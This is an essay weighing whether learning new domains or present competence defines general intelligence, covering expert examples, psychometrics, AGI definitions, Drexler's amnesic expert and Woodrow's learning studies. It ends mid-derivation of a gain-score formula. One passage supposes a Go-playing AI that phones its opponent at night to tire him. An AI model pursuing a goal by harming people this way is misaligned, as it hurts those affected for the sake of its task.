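# Is the ability to learn a new domain the right test of general intelligence? The argument from doctors, physicists and other experts

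## The doctor example and the question it raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, rather than one that does a single thing, such as playing chess. People have disagreed about what AGI requires for nearly as long as the term has existed. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The book defined AGI partly by how many kinds of hard problem a system can already handle in different settings, and partly by whether it can "learn to solve new problems" that it did not know about when it was built.

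General intelligence can be defined as what a person or system can already do across many domains (the competence view) or as the ability to become competent in new ones (the learning view). A new domain here is a field of tasks for which the learner has had no specific training. A system that could pass exams in fifty subjects but could never learn another might well be AGI on the competence view, but it would not be on the learning view.

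A common argument for the learning view starts from human experts such as doctors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* says that a doctor in the United States typically spends four years in medical school after a bachelor's degree, and then three to nine years in internship and residency. This training does not teach her to do research in physics. A physicist typically enters the profession with a doctorate, according to the Bureau's *Physicists and Astronomers*, but cannot treat the doctor's patients. Perhaps neither can repair a car. Yet hardly anyone concludes that they lack general intelligence, and the usual explanation is that the doctor could learn physics if she set out to.

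Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Skilled professionals, such as doctors and physicists, are generally intelligent.
2. Each of them lacks most specialised skills.
3. So general intelligence is not the possession of every skill.
4. The best explanation of why these people count as generally intelligent is that they could learn what they lack.
5. So the test of general intelligence should be a test of learning.

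Only the step to (3) is strictly valid. If general intelligence meant having every skill, the doctor would lack it, but by (1) she has it. Claim (4) is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much better that explanation is than its rivals. Claim (5) is a recommendation about testing, which needs more support than a fact about why people call doctors intelligent.

### What the argument assumes

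The premise that professionals are generally intelligent seems the safest in the argument, since it matches how nearly everyone talks. But Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are specialised and mistake their own range for generality. If they are right, the argument starts from a false premise.

The premise can also cause confusion, because psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something else. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others. A schoolchild with a large vocabulary, for instance, will tend to be better than her classmates at repeating a string of digits backwards, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. The statistical factor that accounts for this pattern is *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and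 Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies, in which he found that a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance in every study, sometimes more. Nobody knows what causes *g*. Researchers compute it from how people's scores vary, so if everyone had identical scores there would be no *g* to find, but nobody would be any less able to learn physics. A high *g* may therefore help explain why one medical student does better than another, but not what the two share that makes both generally intelligent.

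A count of occupations supports the claim that professionals lack most specialised skills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage estimates for more than 800 occupations, and a doctor has usually trained for one of them. Doctors also specialise within medicine. A pathologist examines tissue and fluids, while an anaesthesiologist keeps a patient alive and free of pain during an operation, and neither could safely take over the other's work.

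Transfer, the effect of learning one thing on performing or learning another, could weaken the claim. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) classify studying algebra to get better at geometry as near transfer, because the subjects are closely related, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as far transfer. A cardiologist who moves from adult patients to children presumably benefits from a good deal of near transfer. If years of diagnosing hearts also made her better at diagnosing engines, that would be far transfer, and she would be less ignorant of cars than she seems.

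Deliberate attempts to produce far transfer have had discouraging results. Gobet and Sala combined studies of memory training, video games, chess and music lessons, with 21,968 participants in all. They found near transfer, but the far-transfer effect was zero once they corrected for publication bias and compared trainees only with people who had done some other activity in the meantime. Medical school is longer and richer than a course of memory games, so separate evidence is needed on whether professional training carries over and how doctors and physicists fare outside their fields. A lack of far transfer also doesn't show that people can't learn a second subject. Studying algebra may not help a person learn Chinese, but she can still learn it by studying Chinese. The argument from experts depends on whether she can learn the second subject, not on whether the first one helps.

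The argument depends mostly on the explanation in (4), and on the words "could learn". Someone may be able to learn to drive over a summer with an instructor but not by tomorrow morning from a manual. "She could learn it" therefore has no definite meaning until we state the learning budget, which is the time, examples, instruction and computation a learner may use before being scored. The budget for medicine is very large, since by the bureau's figures training takes seven to thirteen years after a bachelor's degree, much of it under the supervision of people who already have the skill. So the claim that a physicist could become a doctor is about what would happen over roughly a decade of expert teaching, which makes it much weaker than "she could pick it up" suggests.

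The budget a learner needs depends in turn on her prior knowledge, which is whatever she already knows, or has built in, that helps with the new domain. Columbia University's *Columbia Creates Fast-Track MD for PhD Scientists* announced that its medical school had launched a three-year medical degree for biological scientists with PhDs, with the first graduates due in 2016. Prior knowledge from a doctorate in biology therefore saved roughly one year of the usual four.

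Prior knowledge also makes learning ability hard to judge. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (Brod, 2021) discusses a meta-analysis that separated what students know at the end of a course from how much they gained during it. Students who knew more at the start generally knew more at the end, but on average they had not gained more. Prior knowledge sometimes even interferes with learning. In one experiment the paper cites, football experts studied lists of animals that were also team names, and later "remembered" team animals that had never been on the list. So if a doctor does well in a neighbouring field after a month, the result may reflect what she already knew more than her ability to learn, and her final score alone isn't enough to tell.

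Psychologists distinguish between crystallised and fluid intelligence, which is similar to the distinction between competence and learning. Crystallised intelligence is a person's acquired knowledge and skill, and testers measure it with vocabulary and factual questions. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems that this knowledge and skill don't help with, and testers usually measure it with abstract pattern puzzles. A doctor uses crystallised intelligence when she recalls the dose of a common drug, and fluid intelligence when she works out an unfamiliar ticket machine in a country whose language she cannot read. The learning view seems closer to fluid intelligence and the competence view to crystallised, but the two distinctions are not the same.

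The match is loose, though, because a pattern puzzle takes minutes and a new profession takes years, and how the two are linked is a matter for research. According to one long-standing theory, people build up knowledge by *investing* fluid ability in study. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* treats the role of fluid ability in learning gains as well established. But when Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, the pupils' initial fluid scores did not significantly predict how much their crystallised scores changed. The sample and the time span were modest, and most of the earlier studies they review did find the link. Still, (4) assumes that a single capacity would let the doctor learn both physics and car repair, and whether people have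 one general capacity to learn is an open empirical question.

The argument tends to leave out a rival explanation, which is that we may call the doctor generally intelligent because of everything she can already do. When her train is cancelled, she finds another route, warns the clinic that she will be late and asks a neighbour to let the plumber in. This is ordinary competence, the skills that most adults in a society have, such as planning a trip, following instructions or managing a household. The physicist and the mechanic have it too. On this explanation, the three share a broad base of present abilities, and whether any of them could retrain is a separate matter. Defenders of the learning view can answer that people acquired this base by learning. That is true of much of it, but how people acquired these abilities doesn't show what general intelligence consists in.

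The last step of the argument turns an explanation about people into a test for machines. Anyone who could plausibly learn physics can already read, hold a conversation and plan a week, so with people it makes little practical difference whether a tester looks at the ability to learn or at these other abilities. Nothing guarantees that an AI system that can learn will also have the others. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list learning as one of ten cognitive faculties, along with perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and others. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If they are right, a test of learning alone would wrongly pass some systems with serious weaknesses in other faculties.

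With AI, there is also the question of who does the adapting. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, points out that large AI models mostly take on new tasks through human choices about the instructions, the training settings or the documents to look up. Human students have teachers too, so outside help does not by itself disqualify a learner, but a learning test for AI has to take that help into account.

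### The two choices in every definition

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes, which make it easier to see what the doctor example does and does not establish. One axis is capability: the system can *do* the tasks as it stands, or it can *learn* to do them. The other is scope, meaning the range of tasks, for which they list four options:

- anything at all;
- anything important;
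- anything humans can do;
- anything humans can do that is important.

A definition has to take a position on both axes, and the positions are independent of each other.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a "can do" definition that covers important human tasks. Our doctor falls far short of it, since she outperforms most people in only one of more than 800 occupations. OpenAI was describing a machine, so its definition didn't have to be one that an individual person could meet. But the charter's AGI is therefore different from whatever the doctor and the physicist share.

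Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also choose "can do", but with a much smaller range. Their AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they exclude "a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills". They give equal weight to ten components, from general knowledge to speed. One sample physics question asks for the net force on an object moving at constant velocity, which plenty of doctors will remember from school is zero. The doctor in the example would probably do well on the whole battery without learning anything new. The battery does test learning, mostly under long-term memory storage, which counts for a tenth of the total.

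François Chollet's 2019 definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, belongs at the "can learn" end. It treats intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much skill a learner gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. The tester specifies the "scope of tasks", and Chollet himself is interested in a human-like scope. Under this definition, the doctor gets a score rather than a pass or fail, and the score depends on which tasks she has to learn and what she knew beforehand.

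Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to define general intelligence by the ability to learn, for a practical reason. A "can do" definition commits its users to an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas learning has a natural measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than they suggest, because someone still has to choose the tasks, as with a "can do" definition. They limit their own proposal to tasks that humans can do plus other tasks that have utility, but they leave utility undefined. There is also no standard range of tasks to adopt. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* offers an informal idea, that a more general intelligence can predict and steer a wider range of environments, and concedes that no mature formal theory supports it.

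The doctor's ignorance of physics rules out only one definition of general intelligence, the ability to do anything humans can do, where "humans" means humanity as a whole. No single person can do everything that some person or other can do. There are two ways to repair the definition. One is to keep the range of tasks but require only that a generally intelligent being can *learn* any of them. The other is to keep "can do" and narrow the range to what a typical adult can do. The doctor counts as generally intelligent under the second repair, and also under the first if the learning budget is generous and people can learn as widely as (4) supposes. The argument from experts uses the first repair but includes no objection to the second. Choosing between them requires cases where they give different results, such as a person who keeps every ordinary skill but can no longer learn a new one.

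## Why learning seems the right test, and the cases against it

A doctor and a physicist know different things, but both differ far more from a bee. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have no instinct for either, but they can study both, and they have also learned to build skyscrapers, write tax codes and send probes to other planets. Chimpanzees, which share most of our DNA, have done none of this. Writers in the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and worries about the future of AI, use "general intelligence" to name whatever makes the difference, which they take to be the capacity to learn a huge variety of domains for which evolution supplied no instinct. An AGI would have the same capacity, so it could learn fields that its designers never had in mind.

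History partly supports this account. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and they made stone tools. An observer who judged them only by what they could already do would have missed the capacity that later produced farming and physics. But farming and physics took thousands of generations, each passing on some of what it had learned, so this history is better evidence of what humanity can learn than of what one doctor can learn. It shows that people are far more general than chimpanzees, but it doesn't settle whether any given person could master any given field.

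### Figuring out what one does not know

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, on the difference between competence and learning. Byrnes contrasts a picture of AGI as a system that already has a great many skills with one he prefers, in which the system meets a task it has no idea how to do and is "able to figure it out".

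Byrnes develops the idea in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards, a neuroscientist, had said in a podcast interview that no single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. Byrnes rewrites the list so that the system has to *build* something that folds proteins, *build* something that manages traffic, and so on. He thinks such a system is much less obviously impossible. If an AGI were asked to predict how proteins fold and didn't know how, it could download AlphaFold, the AI program that already does this. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AGI would read textbooks and papers and try to invent it.

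Byrnes's human example is John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the number of fields he contributed to. With the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years, the young von Neumann could perhaps have built a program that folds proteins. With a robotics lab instead, he could perhaps have built a robot traffic guard, and with enough money, a factory for new materials. Byrnes thinks that working out what kind of system would do a job, and then building it, is similar from one job to the next, even though knowing about proteins doesn't help with directing traffic. If he is right, poor transfer between subjects matters less than it seems to, because the skill of working things out carries over. This is a thought experiment, though, and he says only "maybe" about each project.

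The example also sets a very high bar. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticizes definitions that demand abilities only geniuses have. Its author agrees with Byrnes that AGI is about solving novel problems, but objects that he asks for it at the level of a genius. Most people could not invent AlphaFold in 30 years, whatever their budget. This objection does not undermine the contrast itself. A person who works out how to use an unfamiliar washing machine has also figured out something she did not know, and a definition could require only that much. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes says that the G in AGI means "general as in not specific", not "general as in universal", and the first sense fits an ordinary person quite well.

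Another difficulty is that figuring something out is different from learning it. A system can predict protein structures by downloading AlphaFold, without learning anything about proteins. Inventing AlphaFold takes more than learning, because nobody yet knows how to do it. A doctor who takes a physics degree is somewhere in between, because she learns what other people already know, with their help. Byrnes's standard is therefore laxer than the argument from experts in one way, because finding a tool counts, and stricter in another, because it requires invention.

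His contrast identifies the kind of ability to look for, but not how much of it is enough. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he complains that people confuse intelligence with "book smarts", and gives the example of founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. Asked where exactly AGI begins, he answers that he doesn't know and doesn't care.

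Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view by considering the term "AGI". In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the term caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. Developers then began pre-training models, which means training them on an enormous body of data before any more specific training. More pre-training made models better at more or less everything, so it seemed to be the way to reach AGI. Sutskever thinks the term and the method overshot, because by the standard they suggest "a human being is not an AGI". He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely instead on continual learning. For an AI system, that means lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

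Sutskever is saying that nobody meets the standard of a finished mind that can already do every job, which the doctor example also shows. He isn't denying that people have general intelligence. He would like to build something more like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know rather little. Someone would tell it to be a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error on the job. Patel described this as a mind that can *learn* to do every job, in contrast to the AGI of OpenAI's charter, which can already do them, and Sutskever agreed.

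A 15-year-old is a convenient example for the learning view because she already has a good deal of ordinary competence. Someone who expects her to become a good doctor is relying on that competence as well as on her ability to learn.

These arguments support three claims that need separate defences. The ability to learn might be *necessary* for general intelligence, so that nothing without it qualifies. It might be *sufficient*, so that anything with it qualifies. Or it might only be the *best evidence* of general intelligence, whatever general intelligence turns out to be. Smoke is good evidence of fire, even though some fires give off little smoke and smoke machines make smoke without fire. Learning could likewise be an excellent test of general intelligence without being the same thing as general intelligence.

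### The expert who can form no new memories

K. Eric Drexler points out in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that we call a child intelligent because she learns and an expert intelligent because she is competent. He argues that an expert who could not form new long-term memories would still be intelligent.

Suppose an illness leaves our doctor with everything she already knew but no way of adding to it. A colleague brings her a patient with a puzzling fever. She asks where the patient has travelled, rules out two infections, notices something odd in the blood results and suggests a test that nobody had thought of. By the next morning she has forgotten the patient. She could never become a physicist now, since she would forget each day's study by the next. If general intelligence required lasting learning, she would have lost it when she fell ill, and it would be hard to explain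 how she still solves cases that her colleagues can't.

People with this condition exist. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ stayed above average. He also got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Amnesia may therefore leave some kinds of lasting learning intact, and Drexler's expert is a purer case of being unable to learn than most patients are.

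Defenders of the learning view can reasonably reply that the doctor did learn, even if the learning lasted only an hour. She worked out what was wrong with the patient by taking in new facts, keeping them in mind and using each one to choose her next question. If someone teaches her a new card game, she will also play it sensibly until she forgets the rules.

The reply works, but it changes the view. In the argument from experts, the doctor counts as generally intelligent because she could learn physics, which takes years of accumulated knowledge. The amnesic doctor can't accumulate knowledge, yet she still seems generally intelligent. If short-term learning is enough in her case, it is hard to see why the healthy doctor's intelligence should depend on whether she could retrain. The same point applies to AI models whose parameters stay fixed after release but which can use what a person tells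 them during a conversation.

If the doctor also loses her short-term learning, she has only her routines. She gives the right treatment when a patient matches a pattern she has met before, but otherwise she cannot adjust, even when someone tells her what is different. She might still be useful in a clinic where most patients have the same few illnesses, but it would be hard to call her generally intelligent, however many routines she had. So learning seems necessary for general intelligence if "learning" includes taking in something unfamiliar and using it for the next few minutes, but lasting learning does not seem necessary.

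Someone who holds the competence view can accept all this, since the amnesic doctor can already deal with unfamiliar problems. The two views then differ only on whether general intelligence requires retaining anything one learns.

Lasting learning is how people become intelligent, but that doesn't make it necessary for intelligence. The doctor had to learn medicine before she fell ill, and a person who had never been able to keep a memory would not have learned to speak, let alone to diagnose fevers. Engineers, however, can copy a trained AI system onto a new machine, and the copy has all the original's abilities without having gone through the training itself.

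### The chess master who took ten years

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue for the competence view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, and conclude that AI already has general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system, one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth, meaning ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each.

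Erika Johnson, who summarised the essay for the University of California, lists what they do *not* require. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect or master every field, because no person does either. It need not work the way a human brain works, and it need not surpass people. Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
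- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few people ever make.

In February 2026 they judged that the best language models had reached the first two. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Johnson cites a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

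Like the argument from experts, this one starts from the fact that nobody can do everything. But Chen and colleagues still judge a system by what it can do, and only require it to do less. The fact that doctors can't do everything therefore supports two quite different conclusions about machines.

Their essay considers the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who takes ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who reaches the same level in one year. Their answer is included in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

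The objection is right that two equally skilled chess players are equally hard to beat, however they learned the game. Every defender of the learning view already accepts this. But nobody thinks mastery of chess is the same thing as general intelligence, and defenders want to know what happens when both players take up law. If the quick learner is quick at law too, she will be ahead of the slow one within months, and the two differ in the ability that the learning view uses as its test. Whether people who learn one thing quickly also learn other things quickly is an empirical question, and the chess example does not help answer it.

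The example also doesn't show that learning is unnecessary, since both masters learned. It is a problem only for those who measure intelligence by the *efficiency* of learning, as François Chollet does. A less demanding test of learning could require only that the learner eventually master the domain.

Even someone who cares only about what a system can do has a reason to ask how fast it learns, because a system that learns too slowly will never become competent in a field that keeps changing. If the rules of chess changed every two years, a player who needed one year to master them would be a master about half the time, and a player who needed ten would never become one. Medicine and law change more slowly than that, but they do change, as do most jobs.

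Chen and colleagues' position also has an internal problem. Most people can learn to drive over a summer or learn a new job in a few months. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all human cognitive tasks, then learning at a human pace appears to be one of those tasks. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows for exceptions, but this would be a rather large one.

The philosopher Daniel Story makes an objection of the same form in the discussion on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is an anthropocentric bias, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Story replies that they defined AGI by human abilities, and that controlling one's movements is one of them. A disembodied alien that communicates by radio might well be intelligent, he says, but it would not have AGI as they characterise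 it.

Elisa Freschi, another of the commenters, thinks the chess comparison badly understates the gap. She argues that an infant learns a language from so few words, and a language model needs so many, that the easiest explanation is that the infant recognises a pattern while the model relies on sheer quantity. When David Duffy asked whether this shows that the two processes have nothing in common, Joshua Harris answered that it was at least strong evidence. It does seem to be evidence that they learn differently. But an infant also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so counting only the words each is exposed to leaves out much of the infant's prior knowledge. And two systems that learn differently could still both be intelligent, as Chen and colleagues claim.

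Will Conner's objection in the same discussion is broader. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply to worries of this kind that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Conner thinks this claim needs much more argument than they give it, and he is right that a comparison with the Oracle of Delphi doesn't settle it. But his list wouldn't support the learning view either, because if he is correct, a system that could learn any subject but never formed a goal of its own would also fall short of general intelligence.

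### The fast learner who knows nothing yet

The amnesic doctor is competent but cannot learn anything lasting. The opposite case would be a machine that can learn any subject ten times faster than the best human student, but that its makers have only just switched on. It cannot answer a question, because it has not yet learned a language. On the learning view it already has general intelligence, while on the competence view it has none so far.

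The obvious reply is that potential differs from achievement. Aristotle noticed that we say a person "can" do something in two senses. Someone who has never studied French can speak it in the sense that she could learn to, while a fluent speaker can speak it in the sense that she already knows how, even when she is silent. Our doctor can do physics only in the first sense, but she can plan a journey in the second. The new machine has every ability, but only in the first sense.

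A defender of the learning view can reply that a capacity to learn is real before anyone uses it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether general intelligence *is* that capacity or something the capacity produces. Ordinary speech gives the learning view only limited support. We do call a quick child intelligent, as Drexler says, but that child can already talk, recognise people and persuade her parents. Most people would hesitate to call a newborn generally intelligent, even though it will probably learn to do all of this.

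Rationalists are fairly comfortable with the idea that a mind could be general and still do less than a person. Evolution gave people specialised abilities, such as throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a machine might lack these and still be able to learn a wide range of subjects. So rationalists warn against treating AGI and "human-level AI" as the same thing. On this usage, the new machine may count as an AGI on its first day, but that would be a strange way to use the term for anyone who wants to know what the machine can do for a patient today.

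The rationalist account also requires a general intelligence to make plans that span several domains, which takes more than learning each one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, considered only legal moves. A more general system with the same aim might learn that its opponent was human, that humans play worse when they are tired and that a phone call at night would wake him, and then might place the call. The system would have to learn about phones and sleep, but even perfect knowledge of each subject would not produce this plan unless the system also saw how they related to Go.

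The range of what a system can learn also matters. *Response to Blake Richards* gives the example of AlphaZero, a later game-playing program. It learns chess with one reward function (the rule that scores its results) and would learn suicide chess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, if given another. It learns impressively from almost nothing, but no reward function would teach it to comfort a patient. The learning view therefore has to specify a wide range of domains.

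The test also depends on how much the teacher may do. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran brings up Alan Turing's idea of a universal machine, which can do whatever any other computing machine does if given a coded description of it. An ordinary laptop is close to being one, apart from its limited memory. So in a sense a new laptop could come to play chess, fill in tax returns or fold proteins, once someone installed the right program. Nobody would call it an AGI for that reason. Easwaran suggests that the intelligence may lie in the code for the machine that the laptop imitates, and somebody else wrote that code.

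Medical students also get a great deal of help from their teachers, so the difference between the student and the laptop is partly one of degree. But no teacher can install medicine in a student. She has to work out how to do the job from lectures, books and patients, which the laptop never does. Any claim that the ability to learn is sufficient for general intelligence has to limit the help a learner can get in some way like this. If the claim also requires a wide range of domains and the ability to connect them, it becomes fairly plausible for rationalists' sense of the term. The ability to learn is not sufficient by itself, and even a system that meets these further requirements may not be able to do anything yet.

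### The look-up table

Chen and colleagues defend their reliance on performance by arguing that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge each other. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies in the Daily Nous discussion with an old objection. In principle, a large enough look-up table could pass any test that a person takes at a keyboard. The table would list every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible next reply beside each one. The machine would find the conversation so far and print the reply. Its answers could be as good as anyone's, but the intelligence would belong only to the people who filled in the table, and Maudlin thinks nobody would call the machine intelligent at all.

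A learning test that looks only at inputs and outputs does not escape the objection. Suppose the tester makes up a card game on the spot, explains the rules and starts to play. Although the game is new, the table contains *every* possible conversation, including the one in which the tester explains exactly these rules and then leads the three of clubs, and it lists a good reply. The machine could not play the game before the explanation and plays it well afterwards, so by its behaviour it has learned.

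The difference is the size of the table. With 30 characters on the keyboard, a tester can type 1,000 characters in 30^1,000 different ways, or about 10^1,477. If the lesson runs to 10,000 characters, the number rises to about 10^14,771. Nobody could build either table, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Maudlin considers this beside the point, because the example is about the concept of intelligence and not about engineering. He is right when the target is a definition, since a single counterexample, however impractical, would refute the claim that intelligence simply is a certain pattern of behaviour. This applies to definitions based on learning behaviour as well as to Chen and colleagues' definition. To exclude the table, a defender of the learning view has to say something about how the learner gets from the lesson to the right move. The amnesic doctor works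 out her move from the rules, whereas the table only contains moves that somebody else worked out.

The size of the look-up table does matter when we use learning as evidence of intelligence. No tester will ever meet a table with 10^1,477 entries, so she can rule out that explanation when a system learns a new card game. But she does have to worry about a system with a very large but limited store of answers, like a student who has memorised past exam papers. Such a system could do well on fifty professional exams, but it would do badly on a game the tester invented after it was built. So a learning test cannot rule out a look-up table in principle, but it does detect the smaller ones that someone might actually build.

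Maudlin's second argument is also about evidence. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we already know that she is a person, and ideally that she isn't looking up the answers on her phone. Similarly, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people have spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit. Maudlin thinks it is not biased to want more evidence from a machine, because we know that engineers built it to produce these outputs. He would more readily accept the same behaviour as evidence of intelligence in a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

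This is a good reason to give machines different tests, but not to conclude that they would fail them. Maudlin goes further and says that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen and colleagues disagree about. A system far too small to store every answer has to produce many of them in some other way, and the look-up table is no evidence about whether that other way amounts to intelligence.

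Learning a new domain does seem to be better evidence of general intelligence in a language model than in a person. No person can memorise more than a tiny fraction of what humanity has written, so someone who talks sensibly about many subjects has probably had to think about some of them. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text, so when it answers a familiar question well, it is harder to tell how much of the answer it worked out and how much it recalled. Testing it in an unfamiliar domain separates the two. Chen and colleagues want the same standards for people and machines, but applying the same standard can require different questions, as it would for an exam candidate who has brought notes.

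This supports a modest version of the claim that learning is the best evidence. For a machine with a vast store of knowledge, learning something new is probably the most informative single thing it could do, though not the only thing worth testing. A philosopher's blog post about the *Nature* essay, *Turing cycles* (2026), describes human-level intelligence as a complicated "grab bag of abilities" that are related but that people are too quick to treat as one. If so, a learning test examines only some of those abilities.

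Passing the test would also be stronger evidence of general intelligence than failing would be of its absence. If a machine learned several unrelated domains with no more help than a student gets, a tester would have strong grounds for calling it generally intelligent. But a machine that failed might be like Drexler's expert, who would fail any course that lasted more than a day.

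## Whether people have one general capacity to learn

A tester can use how well someone learns three subjects to predict how she would do in a fourth only if much the same ability is at work in all four. The argument from experts also depends on the assumption that whatever got the doctor through medical school would get her through a physics degree or an apprenticeship in a garage. Psychologists have been looking for such an ability for over a century, with mixed results.

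### Intelligence as the capacity to learn

In a 1921 symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked a number of psychologists what intelligence was and what research on it should come next. Some of the answers closely resemble the learning view. Colvin thought it most helpful to treat intelligence as equivalent to "the capacity to learn". Rudolf Pintner described an ability to adapt to fairly new situations, and thought it came down to how modifiable a person's nervous system was. Others had quite different ideas. L. L. Thurstone wrote about holding back an instinctive response and trying out alternatives in the imagination.

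Colvin pointed out that the intelligence tests of the day mostly measured what people had already learned, such as the meanings of words and basic arithmetic. Such tests measure the capacity to learn only indirectly, and only if everyone taking them has had the same chance to learn the answers. If two children have sat in the same classroom for years, the one who knows more words has probably learned faster. If only one of them had been to school, their scores would be weak evidence of which one learns better. Similarly, the doctor's knowledge of medicine shows how well she learns compared with her classmates, but not compared with the physicist, who had no medical training.

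Colvin didn't think the capacity to learn was a single thing, either. He described general intelligence as an average of many factors that tend to go together, though far from perfectly. In the same symposium, Thorndike wrote that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers in her head will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and he was certain this would still be so if all thousand had received identical training. To assume that the tests measured some general power behind every intellectual task was, he wrote, "to fly directly in the face of all that is known" about the intellect.

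Thorndike thought that different abilities were related closely enough for a test of one to be a useful guide to the others. In his view, a 12-year-old who scored near the bottom would rarely turn out above average in any large area of mental activity, except through great interest and a lot of time. This exception is a large one for doctors, since people who get through medical school have usually had both.

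### Woodrow's practice experiments

If intelligence is the capacity to learn, people who do well on intelligence tests should improve more than others when they practise something new. Herbert Woodrow tested this in the 1930s. According to *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements* (Stake, 1961), he had people practise activities such as adding numbers, rearranging letters to make words and crossing out letters according to complicated instructions. They kept going until most had nearly stopped improving. Woodrow then subtracted each person's first score from their last. The gains were generally not significantly related to intelligence-test scores.

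In "The Ability to Learn" (1946), Woodrow tried a more refined measure. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's scores and took its steepest slope as the best sign of the ability to improve. The slopes were not closely related to intelligence either, and people who improved quickly at one task did not reliably improve quickly at another. Woodrow concluded that there was no general ability to learn, only abilities for particular tasks.

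A classroom study from the same period had a similar result. In 1941 Dysinger and Gregory compared students' gains over a semester of introductory psychology with their scores on the Army Alpha, an early intelligence test. The correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence tests measure how well people learn. But Woodrow's tasks were narrow, and Stake objects that they required little more than quick perception and skill with numbers. The measurements are also a problem, because people's learning rates on two parallel versions of the same task correlated at only 0.36. If measurement error explains that low figure, learning rates on two *different* tasks, measured equally badly, could not be expected to correlate above 0.36 even if both tasks depended on exactly the same ability. So Woodrow could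 have missed a general ability to learn, or at least badly underestimated it.

### Why gains are hard to measure

Suppose a class takes a physics test in September and a similar one in June, and the teacher subtracts one score from the other to see who learned most. Every score includes some luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. Subtraction removes much of what is real, because most of the students who were ahead in September are still ahead in June, but it keeps the luck from both days. For two tests whose scores are equally spread out, the result is:

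reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

We can derive the formula by setting the variance of each test, a measure of how spread out its scores are, to 1. The variance of the gains is then 2 minus twice the correlation between the tests. The real part of each test's variance equals its reliability. Luck in September is unrelated to luck in June, so the correlation comes entirely from the real parts. The real variance of the gains is therefore the sum of the two reliabilities minus twice the correlation. Dividing this by their total variance and cancelling the 2s gives the formula.

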